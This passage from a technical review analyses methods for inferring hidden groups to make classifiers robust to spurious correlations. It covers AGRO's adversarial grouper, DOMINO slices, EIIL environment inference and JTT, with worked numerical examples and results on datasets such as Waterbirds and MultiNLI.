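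The paper's appendix writes the objective in the other order, with the maximum over φ outside and the minimum over θ inside, which is generally a different problem. Suppose there are two classifiers and two groupings. One classifier has a worst-group loss of 2.0 under the first grouping and 0.5 under the second, and the other classifier has the reverse. If the classifier is chosen first, as in the main text, some grouping will give it a loss of 2.0. If the grouping is chosen first, as in the appendix, some classifier will have a loss of only 0.5. The main text's order would protect against unknown groups, because it requires the classifier to do well under every grouping. The two orders give the same value when the loss is convex in θ and concave in φ, but neural networks satisfy neither condition. The discrepancy doesn't affect the published results, because the algorithm alternates between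 updating the two networks and doesn't fully solve either problem.

### What the grouper receives

The grouper is a small network with two layers and a softmax, a function that turns its m outputs into probabilities. It does not see the picture or sentence itself. Paranjape and colleagues give it a feature vector for each training example, made of four parts:

- the representation of the input in a pretrained network, before any training on the task
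- the representation in the same network after fine-tuning on the task
- the recorded label
- the probabilities that an ERM classifier assigns to each label

If the classifier relies on the spurious feature, the fine-tuned representation probably encodes it. The pretrained representation includes properties of the input that fine-tuning may have discarded, and Paranjape and colleagues expect it to be less specific to one dataset. The label and the predicted probabilities show which examples the ERM classifier gets wrong and which class it predicts instead.

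The predicted probabilities would be useless to the grouper if they came from a classifier that had already fitted the same examples. A large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. Its predictions would then match the labels for these birds as well as for waterbirds on water, so the grouper could not use them to find where the network would fail on new pictures.

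AGRO therefore uses K-fold cross-validation, which splits the training set into K parts. For each part, a separate classifier trains on all the others, then predicts the labels of the part it has not seen. With five parts, each classifier would train on about 45 of the waterbirds on land and predict the other 11. If it relies on the background, it will misclassify many of those 11 as landbirds, and these errors go into the feature vectors.

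The held-out predictions are only inputs to the grouper, however. The losses it is trained to raise are the current classifier's losses on its own training data. If that classifier fitted the data perfectly, these losses would be close to zero and the grouper would have almost nothing to learn from. AGRO avoids this by stopping the first classifier's training after three passes through the data.

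### Why the grouper starts from clusters

If the grouper starts training from random parameters, it can end up putting every example in one group, which turns group DRO back into ERM. To prevent this, Paranjape and colleagues first train the grouper to reproduce clusters from DOMINO, a method that searches for groups of similar examples on which a model makes systematic errors.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, call such a group a slice. Their error-aware mixture model assumes that each example belongs to one slice, and that each slice j has

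- a size π(j), the probability that an example belongs to it
- a normal distribution N(j) over the example's representation z
- a distribution a(j) over recorded labels y
- a distribution b(j) over predicted labels ŷ

Within a slice, the model treats the representation, the label and the prediction as independent. It then looks for the slices that make the data most probable, by maximising

Σ over i of log Σ over j of π(j) × N(j)(z) × a(j)(y)^γ × b(j)(ŷ)^γ

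where z, y and ŷ are those of example i. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates two steps. It computes the probability that each example belongs to each slice given the current slices, and then re-estimates each slice from its probable members.

The exponent γ sets the weight of the classifier's errors relative to appearance. Take two slices of waterbirds with equal size and the same label distribution, where the classifier calls 90% of the first slice landbirds and 5% of the second. For a bird called a landbird, the prediction favours the first slice by a factor of 18 at γ = 1 and by 18 to the tenth power, or about 3.6 trillion, at γ = 10. Small differences in appearance also add up over a representation's many dimensions. An advantage of 0.05 in log density on each of 128 dimensions amounts to a factor of about 600. So the representation can easily outweigh the error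 at γ = 1, while the error usually matters more at γ = 10. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. AGRO uses γ = 1 on every dataset, so its first clusters probably depend more on appearance than DOMINO's slices do.

It matters that the model treats labels and predictions as separate variables. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending the loss to the representation before clustering often failed, probably because one extra number made little difference among so many. The loss also doesn't distinguish the direction of an error, since a landbird mistaken for a waterbird can have the same loss as a waterbird mistaken for a landbird. *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the method, suggests that it outperforms earlier algorithms because its slices each contain a single type of error.

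This advantage does not extend to spurious correlations, the case that matters most for AGRO. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested slice discovery on 1,235 trained classifiers with known weak slices, and DOMINO found 36% of those slices. When they compared clustering algorithms, their mixture model did much better than the others on rare subclasses and on slices with wrong labels. On slices created by a spurious correlation, it did worse than a baseline that sorts examples by recorded and predicted label. This is understandable, because when a classifier relies on the background, most of its mistakes are already examples whose background contradicts their label. A trained classifier's own representations were generally a poor basis for finding slices, but they came much closer to the alternatives when the slices came from spurious correlations, which supports AGRO's use of fine-tuned representations.

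DOMINO starts its clusters from those same combinations of recorded and predicted label. Starting from appearance alone had produced slices that mixed right and wrong predictions. MultiNLI has three labels and so nine combinations, which is also the number of groups AGRO uses there. Paranjape and colleagues transfer DOMINO's clusters to AGRO by training the grouper for 10 epochs (passes through the data) to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its group probabilities and DOMINO's. The grouper then begins the game with groups that already differ in their losses.

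### The classifier's update

In what Paranjape and colleagues call the primary round, the grouper stays frozen and the classifier trains with the greedy group DRO update, adapted to soft membership. In each minibatch B, a group's loss is the sum S(g) = Σ P(i, g) ℓ(i), and its share of the data is Σ P(i, g) / |B|. The algorithm averages each with its running value from earlier batches, ranks the groups by running loss, and updates θ by gradient descent on Σ q(g) S(g). As before, the weight q(g) is 1/α for groups in the worst α-fraction and 0.1 for the other groups.

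In the appendix, the α-fraction is a share of the examples rather than of the groups. It consists of the highest-loss groups that together make up that share of the data, and the running shares are used to determine how many groups that takes.

S(g) is a sum, so the classifier can concentrate on a group merely because it is large. A group of 40 easy pictures with a loss of 0.2 each has a sum of 8.0 and ranks above a group of three hard pictures with a loss of 2.0 each, which has a sum of 6.0.

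Even a correct ranking helps only if the groups separate the right examples. An example in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* can be adapted to birds. Suppose there are two groups, each with half its pictures on land backgrounds and half on water. In the first group, the water pictures all show waterbirds, and the land pictures are evenly split between waterbirds and landbirds. In the second, the land pictures all show landbirds, and the water pictures are evenly split. Predicting the bird from the background is right for 75% of each group, and therefore for 75% of any mixture of them, so no choice of group weights makes the background less useful. The paper's remedy is to reweight examples within each group as well, whereas AGRO tries to find better groups.

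### The grouper's update

In the adversary round, the classifier is frozen and the grouper trains. Each minibatch goes through four steps, and the group weights are the reverse of the classifier's:

1. Compute P(i, g) for the batch from the current φ.
2. Compute each group's sum S(g) and its share, this time from the current batch only.
3. Give the worst α-fraction of groups a weight of α and all others a weight W of 1.
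4. Move φ up the gradient of Σ q(g) S(g).

Paranjape and colleagues describe this as the converse of the classifier's update and as a practical way to maximise the worst group's loss. But a small calculation shows that the printed steps do the opposite.

This example uses a batch of four pictures, one from each known group of Waterbirds, with the losses below, and two inferred groups. Each inferred group has a total membership of 2.0, or half the batch, so with α = 0.5 exactly one group counts as worst.

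| Picture | Loss | Membership in group 1 | Membership in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Landbird on water | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The sum for group 1 is 0.03 + 0.48 + 1.60 + 0.09 = 2.20, and the sum for group 2 is 1.00. Group 1 is worse both in total and on average (1.10 against 0.50).

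The classifier's update concentrates on the pictures with unusual backgrounds, as intended. If the running values equal those of this batch, group 1 gets a weight of 2 and group 2 a weight of 0.1. A picture's weight is then 2 × P(i, 1) + 0.1 × P(i, 2), which comes to 1.62 for the waterbird on land, 1.24 for the landbird on water, and 0.67 for each of the two pictures with the usual background.

For the grouper's update, group 1 gets a weight of 0.5 and group 2 a weight of 1. Each picture contributes 0.5 × P(i, 1) × ℓ(i) + P(i, 2) × ℓ(i) to the quantity the grouper raises. Since P(i, 2) = 1 − P(i, 1), this equals ℓ(i) − 0.5 × P(i, 1) × ℓ(i). Moving a picture out of group 1 always increases this quantity, and the gain is largest for the picture with the highest loss. The table compares this effect with the change in group 1's average loss, which the grouper should raise according to the objective.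 A positive number means the picture should move into group 1.

| Picture | Gradient from the pseudocode | Gradient of group 1's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Landbird on water | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Waterbird on land | −1.00 | +0.45 |
| Waterbird on water | −0.15 | −0.40 |

The two disagree about the waterbird on land, the picture that the worst group should contain. Suppose each picture's log-odds of membership in group 1 can be adjusted separately, and the step size is 5 so that the change is visible. After one step, the probability of membership falls from 0.80 to 0.64 for the waterbird on land and from 0.60 to 0.48 for the landbird on water, while the others barely move. Group 1's summed loss falls from 2.20 to 1.78 and its average loss from 1.10 to 1.06. A real grouper cannot adjust each picture separately, but the gradient it receives points the same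 way.

The result does not depend on these numbers. Memberships add up to one, so the group sums always add up to the total loss of the batch, which the grouper cannot change. With W = 1, the quantity it raises is

total loss − (1 − α) × (summed loss of the worst groups)

For any α below 1 and any number of groups, raising this quantity means lowering the summed loss of the worst groups.

So the printed update evens out the sums. In the example it stops when each group has a sum of 1.6, which very different groupings satisfy. Every picture could be split equally between the groups, which would make them useless. Or group 1 could hold only a 0.8 membership of the waterbird on land, with an average loss of 2.0, and group 2 everything else, with an average of 0.5, which would be an excellent grouping. The update can stop at either grouping, so the outcome depends heavily on the clusters the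 grouper starts from.

The printed update also does not fit the reported collapse into one group, because it moves loss away from whichever group has the most. From a random start, it would more likely leave memberships nearly even. Every group would then resemble the whole dataset, and the classifier's update would again amount to ERM. An update that gave the worst group the larger weight would cause the collapse. With weights of 2 and 0.1, for example, all four pictures move into group 1. The experiments may have used a different update from the printed one, and checking the code that Paranjape and colleagues released would settle this. Whichever update they ran, the adversary round improved on DOMINO's clusters alone in their ablations.

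To follow the paper's stated objective, an implementation of AGRO should train the grouper to raise the average loss of the worst groups, where a group's average loss is S(g) divided by its total membership. Each group's weight should also stay at or below the cap p(g; φ)/α. Dividing by membership removes the reward for putting every example in one group, but the cap is still needed to keep the worst group from shrinking to a single outlier.

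### The procedure in practice

The pseudocode allows any number of rounds, but Paranjape and colleagues disclose in the appendix that they used only one (R = 1). More rounds brought no further gain and cost a great deal, since the feature vectors have to be recomputed for each new classifier. The complete procedure is therefore:

1. Train the K held-out classifiers and build the feature vectors.
2. Fit DOMINO's clusters and train the grouper to reproduce them.
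3. Train a weak classifier for three epochs. The groups are random at this point, so this is ordinary ERM.
4. Freeze the classifier and train the grouper against it for a few epochs.
5. Freeze the grouper and train the final classifier with the greedy group DRO update, for as many epochs as the ERM baseline.

This procedure is a sequence of stages more than a game. The grouper trains only against the weak classifier, never against the final one. If the final classifier stops using the background but starts relying on something else, there is no later round to detect the new failure. The objective is to find a classifier that does well under every grouping, but one round trains a classifier for only a single grouping.

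When Paranjape and colleagues switched between the two networks at every minibatch, worst-group accuracy was lower than with long alternating phases, perhaps because the classifier never had a stable set of groups to improve on. They also tracked how often examples changed groups during the adversary round, and found many changes early on and few later. This suggests that the groups settle, but not necessarily into the worst possible ones.

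Most of the extra computation comes from the held-out classifiers. If AGRO used five parts on MultiNLI and trained each held-out classifier for three epochs on four fifths of the data, these classifiers would train for the equivalent of 12 epochs on the full dataset in total. With the weak classifier's three epochs and the final classifier's 15, the total would be 30, twice as many as the ERM baseline. The grouper adds little because it is small. A second round would require another 12 epochs just to rebuild the features.

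### Settings and sensitivity

The final settings for the seven datasets were as follows. In every case the grouper's hidden layer had 64 units.

| Dataset | α | Groups (m) | Grouper epochs | Final classifier epochs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.2 | 9 | 5 | 15 | 144 |
| CivilComments | 0.2 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 192 |
| CelebA | 0.4 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 48 |
| Waterbirds | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 20 | 48 |
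| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 20 | 128 |
| QQP (paraphrased questions) | 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 128 |
| COCO (seven kinds of object) | 0.4 | 24 | 4 | 10 | 128 |

Paranjape and colleagues started their search for the number of groups, m, at twice the number of labels, assuming that one spurious feature divides each class in two. All the final values of m are higher. They also aimed for 16 examples per group in each batch, so that every group would have some members. MultiNLI and CivilComments meet this target exactly, but CelebA batches average only four examples per group. Sums over so few examples are noisy, which makes the running values in the classifier's update more important.

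Performance is most sensitive to α and m, and the two settings interact. If the m groups are equal in size, the worst α-fraction contains about αm of them, which is roughly 2 of 9 on MultiNLI, 5 of 12 on CelebA and 10 of 24 on COCO. α also sets how unequal the weights are. Examples in the worst groups count 50 times as much as the rest at α = 0.2 (a weight of 5 against 0.1) and 25 times as much at α = 0.4.

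As α approaches 1, the worst fraction comes to include every group and all the weights approach 1, which explains why a high α moved the MultiNLI results towards those of ERM. The right values of α and m depend on how many failures the classifier has and how common they are, which is unknown when the spurious correlation is unknown.

### Soft groups learned from some attribute labels

Soft assignment does not require an adversary. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, introduced PG-DRO, which trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute from a small annotated set and uses its probabilities as group memberships. A picture whose background shows both a lake and its shore can then belong partly to two groups. PG-DRO divides each group's loss by the group's total membership, which AGRO's pseudocode does not do. On CelebA, PG-DRO reached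 a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with 988 annotated images, compared with 88.7% for group DRO with annotations for the whole training and validation sets. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, train the grouper and the classifier together. Their grouper learns whichever memberships lead to the lowest worst-group loss on a validation set, even if they don't predict the attribute accurately, so it works with the classifier instead of against it. That validation set must have known groups, so both methods require someone to name the spurious attribute first.

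## EIIL: groups chosen to break an invariance

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) also uses an adversary to split the training data, but this adversary maximises how much the labels for the same evidence differ between two groups, rather than the worst group's loss. For example, if pictures with water in the background nearly all show waterbirds in one group and landbirds in the other, a classifier that must treat both groups alike cannot rely on the water.

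### The invariance condition

The idea comes from invariant learning, where groups are called environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with photographs of cows from two countries. Green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from the other. A classifier trained on the pooled pictures can use pasture as a cue for cows, but the difference in percentages between countries suggests that the link between pasture and cows is spurious.

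Write Φ(x) for the representation, meaning whatever the classifier extracts from an input x before it predicts. The representation is invariant if

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e1] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e2]

for every value h and every pair of environments e1 and e2. With labels 0 and 1, the expectation is the probability of label 1, so the same representation must imply the same label probabilities in every environment. A representation that ignores its input can meet this condition and still predict nothing, so training must also keep the ordinary loss low.

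Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one final classifier is optimal in every environment at once. An exact solution would need a separate optimisation inside each training step, so Arjovsky and colleagues substitute a penalty, IRMv1. Let f be the classifier's logit, a score that is positive when it predicts label 1 and negative when it predicts label 0. Let R(e) be the average loss in environment e after multiplying every logit by a number w. IRMv1 minimises

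Σ over e of [ R(e) + λ × (dR(e)/dw)² ], with w = 1

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the derivative is not zero, making all the logits larger or smaller would lower the loss in that environment, so the classifier is too timid or too confident there. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each example contributes (p − y) × f to the derivative, where p is the predicted probability of label 1.

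IRM is guaranteed to find an invariant predictor only under restrictive assumptions, such as linear data and many environments. Creager and colleagues also cite a large benchmark study in which no invariant learner, including IRM, consistently beat ERM.

### Three steps

IRM needs environments as an input. EIIL supplies them as follows:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example i a probability q(i) of belonging to environment 1, and 1 − q(i) of belonging to environment 2. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to maximise the reference model's IRMv1 penalty, leaving out the loss term.
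3. Draw a hard assignment from the probabilities, and train a new classifier from scratch on the two environments with IRM or group DRO.

The second step keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the environment assignments to maximise the penalty that IRM minimises. It took 20,000 updates on Waterbirds but added little computing time, because the reference model's logits need to be computed only once. The whole procedure ran for 4.74 hours, compared with 4.72 for group DRO alone.

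Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the classifier and updating the assignments, but found no benefit. They also mention the conceptual difficulty that the final classifier should be invariant across every set of environments found along the way. AGRO's experiments also ended up using a single round.

### Proposition 1 on forty pictures

Creager and colleagues measure how much a split violates the invariance condition by averaging |E[y | Φ(x), e1] − E[y | Φ(x), e2]| over the examples. This sufficiency gap lies between 0 and 1 when the labels are 0 and 1. Their Proposition 1 assumes a binary label y, a binary spurious feature z and a binary valid feature v. If the reference model predicts from z alone, the gap is largest when one environment holds the examples with y = z and the other holds those with y ≠ z. Conversely, for that split, a model that uses only z has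 the largest possible gap.

In the example below of forty coloured digits, red goes with label 1 in 80% of cases, and a high digit (5 to 9) goes with label 1 in 75%. Colour is the spurious feature and shape is the valid one, though some labels are wrong.

| Picture | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, high digit | 12 | 1 |
| Red, low digit | 4 | 3 |
| Green, high digit | 3 | 4 |
| Green, low digit | 1 | 12 |

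Take a reference model that uses only colour and predicts label 1 with probability 0.8 for red and 0.2 for green. Its logits are +1.39 and −1.39. A picture whose colour agrees with its label contributes −0.28 to the derivative, and one whose colour disagrees contributes +1.11. EIIL's pseudocode divides each environment's sum by the size of the whole dataset and adds up the absolute values without squaring them. Four possible splits then compare as follows, with the two environments' figures separated by a slash:

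| Split | Pictures | Label 1 among red | Label 1 among high digits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical halves | 20 / 20 | 80% / 80% | 75% / 75% | 0 |
| Colour agrees with label, or not | 32 / 8 | 100% / 0% | 75% / 75% | 0.44 |
| Shape agrees with label, or not | 30 / 10 | 80% / 80% | 100% / 0% | 0 |
| Label 1, or label 0 | 20 / 20 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 |

The colour split has the largest penalty and a sufficiency gap of 1. An invariant learner trained on this split has to drop colour, because red implies label 1 in one environment and label 0 in the other. A high digit implies label 1 with probability 75% in both. The split also helps group DRO, because the colour rule misclassifies every picture in the smaller environment.

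### Splitting by label or by error

Creager and colleagues derive a shortcut that avoids the gradient search. They sort the examples into bins with similar reference predictions. Within each bin, they put all the examples with label 1 in one environment and the rest in the other, so the two environments have no labels in common.

However, the rule does not determine which environment should receive label 1 in each bin. The example has two bins, red and green. Assigning label 1 to the first environment in both bins splits the examples by label. Assigning it to the first environment among red pictures and to the second among green ones gives the colour split, which also separates the reference model's correct predictions from its errors. Both splits have a sufficiency gap of 1, but the split by label is useless to an invariant learner, because no feature can have the same meaning in both environments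 when every example in an environment has the same label. Group DRO can still run on the split by label, but it only balances the classes.

The appendix to the EIIL paper proves that splitting by label maximises the IRMv1 penalty as well as the gap, but the proof computes the penalty separately for each bin. The actual penalty adds the bins together first. In the example, the contributions of red and green pictures then cancel, so the penalty in the last row of the table is 0.

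For two classes, the penalty in the pseudocode can be maximised exactly. An example's contribution (p − y) × f is positive when the reference model gets it wrong and negative when the model gets it right. Contributions of opposite sign partly cancel within an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment holds all the errors and the other all the correct predictions. The split that the gradient search is meant to find can therefore be read directly from the reference model's mistakes. Consistent with this, Creager and colleagues found that gradient search brought no improvement over a plain error split on CivilComments. On ColoredMNIST, the confident reference model filled only two bins, so the shortcut became an error split. It gave 69.0% test accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the gradient search.

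### How the target differs from AGRO's

AGRO's adversary looks for groups with a high average loss, which favours concentrating on the worst examples, whereas EIIL's objective favours collecting every error, however small its loss. The eight bird pictures used earlier to illustrate the unrestricted adversary show the difference. The classifier gets four of them wrong (A to D), since their losses are all 0.8 or more and a two-class prediction is wrong when its cross-entropy loss exceeds 0.69. Separating these four from the rest gives an EIIL penalty of 0.72, while isolating the mislabelled picture A, as the unrestricted adversary does, gives 0.50. EIIL therefore separates the pictures whose background matches their label from those whose background does not, without any minimum group size.

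Ambiguous examples also affect the two methods differently. If a picture is so blurred that the reference model gives each label a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 whatever its label. This is higher than the loss on most easy pictures, so the picture can belong in AGRO's worst group. But its logit is zero, so it adds nothing to EIIL's penalty. Mislabelled examples that the model predicts confidently are still a problem for EIIL, because they end up among the errors with the genuine exceptions.

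### The experiments of 2021

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on four datasets. The figures are percentages, and the comparison method in the last column differs from row to row.

| Dataset and score | ERM | EIIL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 (IRM, handcrafted environments) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 (group DRO, known groups) |
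| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 (group DRO, identity annotations) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1 | 78.8 | 61.3 (ARL) |

In this version of ColoredMNIST, colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, and one trained on greyscale images reached 72.6%. EIIL received the two training environments pooled together and used IRM in its last step. It beat IRM trained on the original environments because those environments differ little. For a classifier that uses only colour, the handcrafted split has a sufficiency gap of 0.1, and a split by whether colour agrees with the label has a gap of 1. The difference in accuracy between EIIL and IRM is modest, with standard deviations of 2.3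 and 2.7 points over ten runs. ARL, which weights individual examples adversarially, reached only 20.7%.

On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues stopped the reference model after one pass through the data and trained group DRO on the inferred environments. The two minority groups mostly ended up in the same environment. Worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points over ERM, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

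EIIL's score on CivilComments is weaker evidence for environment inference than it appears. With 269,038 training comments, Creager and colleagues used the error split instead of the gradient search and tuned the reference model along with everything else. They ended up with a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label. Its errors are all the comments of the other class, so EIIL became group DRO with the class labels as groups, as they acknowledge. The gain of 5.4 points over ERM therefore came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, and does not show whether EIIL can find a spurious correlation in text. Paranjape and colleagues later used class labels as groups when they ran EIIL on their own large datasets, because they found the full method hard to scale.

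Adult-Confounded is a resampled version of the Adult income data. In the training set, 94% of men and 6% of women have a high income, and the test set reverses these figures. A rule based on sex alone would be right for 94% of the training examples and 6% of the test examples. In an ablation, IRM reached 17.6% test accuracy with random environments and 79.8% with environments inferred by EIIL. Without the IRMv1 penalty, the inferred environments still gave 69.2%, because averaging the loss within each environment gives more weight to examples in the smaller one. The inferred split therefore accounts for most of the gain over random environments, and the penalty adds about ten points.

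### When the reference model has learned the right feature

EIIL makes the final classifier drop whatever the reference model relied on, which helps only if that was the wrong feature. Suppose the reference model for the forty pictures uses shape. The worst split then separates pictures whose shape agrees with the label from those whose shape does not. As the third row of the table shows, red now implies label 1 in 80% of cases in both environments, so colour looks invariant and IRM learns to ignore shape.

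Creager and colleagues produced this failure by varying the share of wrong labels in ColoredMNIST. Colour agrees with the label for 85% of the training images on average, so shape is the better cue when fewer than 15% of the labels are wrong. With more than 20% wrong labels, ERM learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with handcrafted environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded colour classifier, EIIL did well at every noise level, which confirms that the reference model caused the failure. EIIL also fails if colour is the true feature, and *ZIN* (2022) proves that no method can rule out that possibility from inputs and labels alone.

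A reference model can also fit the data too well. Creager and colleagues found that reference models trained for longer worked less well on Waterbirds, and they suspect that ERM relies most on the background early in training. The formula for the penalty suggests another reason. If the reference model gets every training example right, all the contributions have the same sign and every possible split has the same penalty, so the search has no gradient to follow.

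Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, make this dependence their main objection to earlier methods, including EIIL. In their Waterbirds illustration, a method that infers groups from a first classifier's errors reached 79% worst-group accuracy when they stopped training that classifier at exactly the right moment, and 68% without early stopping. They explain that if the classifier gets half of the minority examples right, that half is grouped with the majority, so both environments contain a mixture. The right moment to stop is hard to find without annotated groups.

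### Later work with EIIL's partitions

*Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions* (Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) adapted EIIL to problems with nine classes, although Paranjape and colleagues describe EIIL as limited to two. For each class, Ahmed and colleagues trained a small network to predict an example's environment from the reference model's features, instead of learning a separate probability for every example. They limited how sharply the networks' outputs could change with their inputs, to stop the networks from memorising hard examples. They trained the reference model for one epoch, as in the Waterbirds experiment.

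In Ahmed and colleagues' datasets, 80% of the images in each class had a colour or background typical of the class, and the other 20% had unrelated ones. In the test set, each object had a background typical of another class. The researchers trained several methods on the same inferred partitions, including their own, predictive group invariance (PGI). For each class, PGI penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. In the table below, partition accuracy is the percentage agreement with the true majority and minority groups, and the other columns give percentage accuracy on the recombined test images.

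| Dataset | Partition accuracy | ERM | IRMv1 | Group DRO | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 97.3 | 38.7 | 55.2 | 79.2 | 98.5 |
| Objects on plain colours | 98.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| Objects on photographed scenes | 80.4 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 36.3 |

The first two rows show that a nearly perfect partition is not enough. On the plain colours, IRMv1 gained one point, Group DRO 42 and PGI 50, but Group DRO's accuracy on images like those in training fell from 90.6% to 43.1%. On the photographed scenes, the partition was poor. If the reported figure is plain accuracy, putting every image in the majority group would have scored about as well. PGI reached 42.7% with the true partition, so errors in the inferred one lowered its accuracy by about six points.

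EIIL can fail when there is a second spurious feature, even with a perfect reference model. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) prove this in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* for two spurious features that are independent given the label. The reference model follows the stronger feature wherever the two conflict, so its errors are the examples where the stronger feature disagrees with the label. The weaker feature then predicts the label equally well in both environments, as shape did in the forty pictures, so the invariant learner keeps using it.

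To test this, Chen and colleagues added a second cue, a patch, to coloured digits. A perfect classifier would score 75%. With IRM as the final step and settings chosen on data from the test distribution, ERM reached 54.5% and EIIL 63.6%. Replacing EIIL's inferred environments with the true majority and minority groups gave only 63.9%, so better inference would have helped little. Their method, SCILL, keeps dividing the data until the reference model's predictions no longer indicate the label within a group, and reweights the examples so that every group has the same label proportions. SCILL reached 67.5%.

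The reweighting addresses the weakness of splits by label. On MultiNLI, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one of EIIL's environments and 0.17 in the other. When label proportions differ that much, even a feature unrelated to the spurious correlation can violate the invariance condition.

Some recent methods infer environments without an adversary. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) chooses the assignment that minimises the model's overall risk instead of maximising a violation of invariance, and *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) uses K-means clustering.

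## Group labels from mistakes and clusters, without an adversary

For two classes, the best split that EIIL's adversary can find separates a reference model's mistakes from its correct predictions. Other methods skip the search and either use the mistakes directly or cluster the features of a trained network. These methods need no second optimiser, so an adversarial grouper is worth adding only if it finds groups that they miss.

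### JTT: a second classifier trained on the first one's mistakes

JTT, the method of *Just Train Twice*, trains a classifier by ERM, stops after T epochs, and collects the training examples that this classifier gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier on the same data with every example in this error set repeated λ times. The second classifier minimises

λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on all other examples)

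so λ = 1 gives ERM again. JTT doesn't use group DRO, only a fixed extra weight for the mistakes.

Training of the first classifier has to stop early, because a large network can eventually fit every training example, which would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked well, while much shorter or longer training lowered the final worst-group accuracy.

The table below shows what the Waterbirds error set contained, calculated from the recall and enrichment figures in *Just Train Twice*. The set has about 257 pictures.

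| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set | Share of the group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 19% | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 27% | 37% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 53% | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 1% | 0.1% |

The two minority groups make up 46% of the error set but only 5% of the training set. However, more than half of the mistakes are waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. The likely reason is class imbalance, since waterbirds are less than a quarter of the data. Removing these pictures from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's gain comes from rebalancing the classes. Replacing each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group barely changed accuracy (86.0%), so JTT depends more on the mix of groups in the set than on the particular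 pictures.

### When mistakes point to minority groups

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use Bayes' rule to show why mistakes tend to come from minority groups. Suppose the label and the attribute each take two values, coded so that they agree in the majority groups and disagree in the minority groups. Let ρ be the share of training examples where they agree. The derivation assumes simplicity bias, meaning that the network learns simple features first, so early in training its prediction matches the attribute with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small.

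In a majority group, the attribute gives the right answer, so the network makes a mistake only when it deviates, with probability ε. In a minority group, the attribute gives the wrong answer, so the network makes a mistake whenever it follows the attribute, with probability 1 − ε. Mistakes on majority examples therefore make up a fraction ερ of all the data, and mistakes on minority examples a fraction (1 − ε)(1 − ρ). The minority share of the mistakes is

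(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

In Waterbirds, ρ is 0.95, so a sample of 1,000 pictures has 950 from the majority groups and 50 from the minority groups. If ε is 0.02, the network gets 19 of the majority pictures and 49 of the minority pictures wrong. The minority groups then make up 49/68, or 72%, of the mistakes, about 14 times their share of the data.

Other values of ρ and ε give these minority shares:

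| Deviation ε | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 72% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 69% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Minority examples make up half of the mistakes when ε = 1 − ρ, and at ε = 0.5 they are no more common among the mistakes than in the data. At the same ε, a stronger correlation lowers the minority share of the mistakes, because there are fewer minority examples to get wrong. For example, at ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, two thirds of the mistakes come from the majority.

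The derivation also requires ε to be the same in the majority and minority groups, which the JTT error set contradicts. JTT's first classifier misclassified about 3% of the majority pictures and 49% of the minority pictures. With ε = 0.03, the formula predicts that it would misclassify 97% of the minority pictures, and that they would make up 63% of the error set rather than the actual 46%. The enrichment is determined by the ratio of the minority error rate to the majority error rate, which falls as the network starts to learn the birds themselves or memorise the exceptions.

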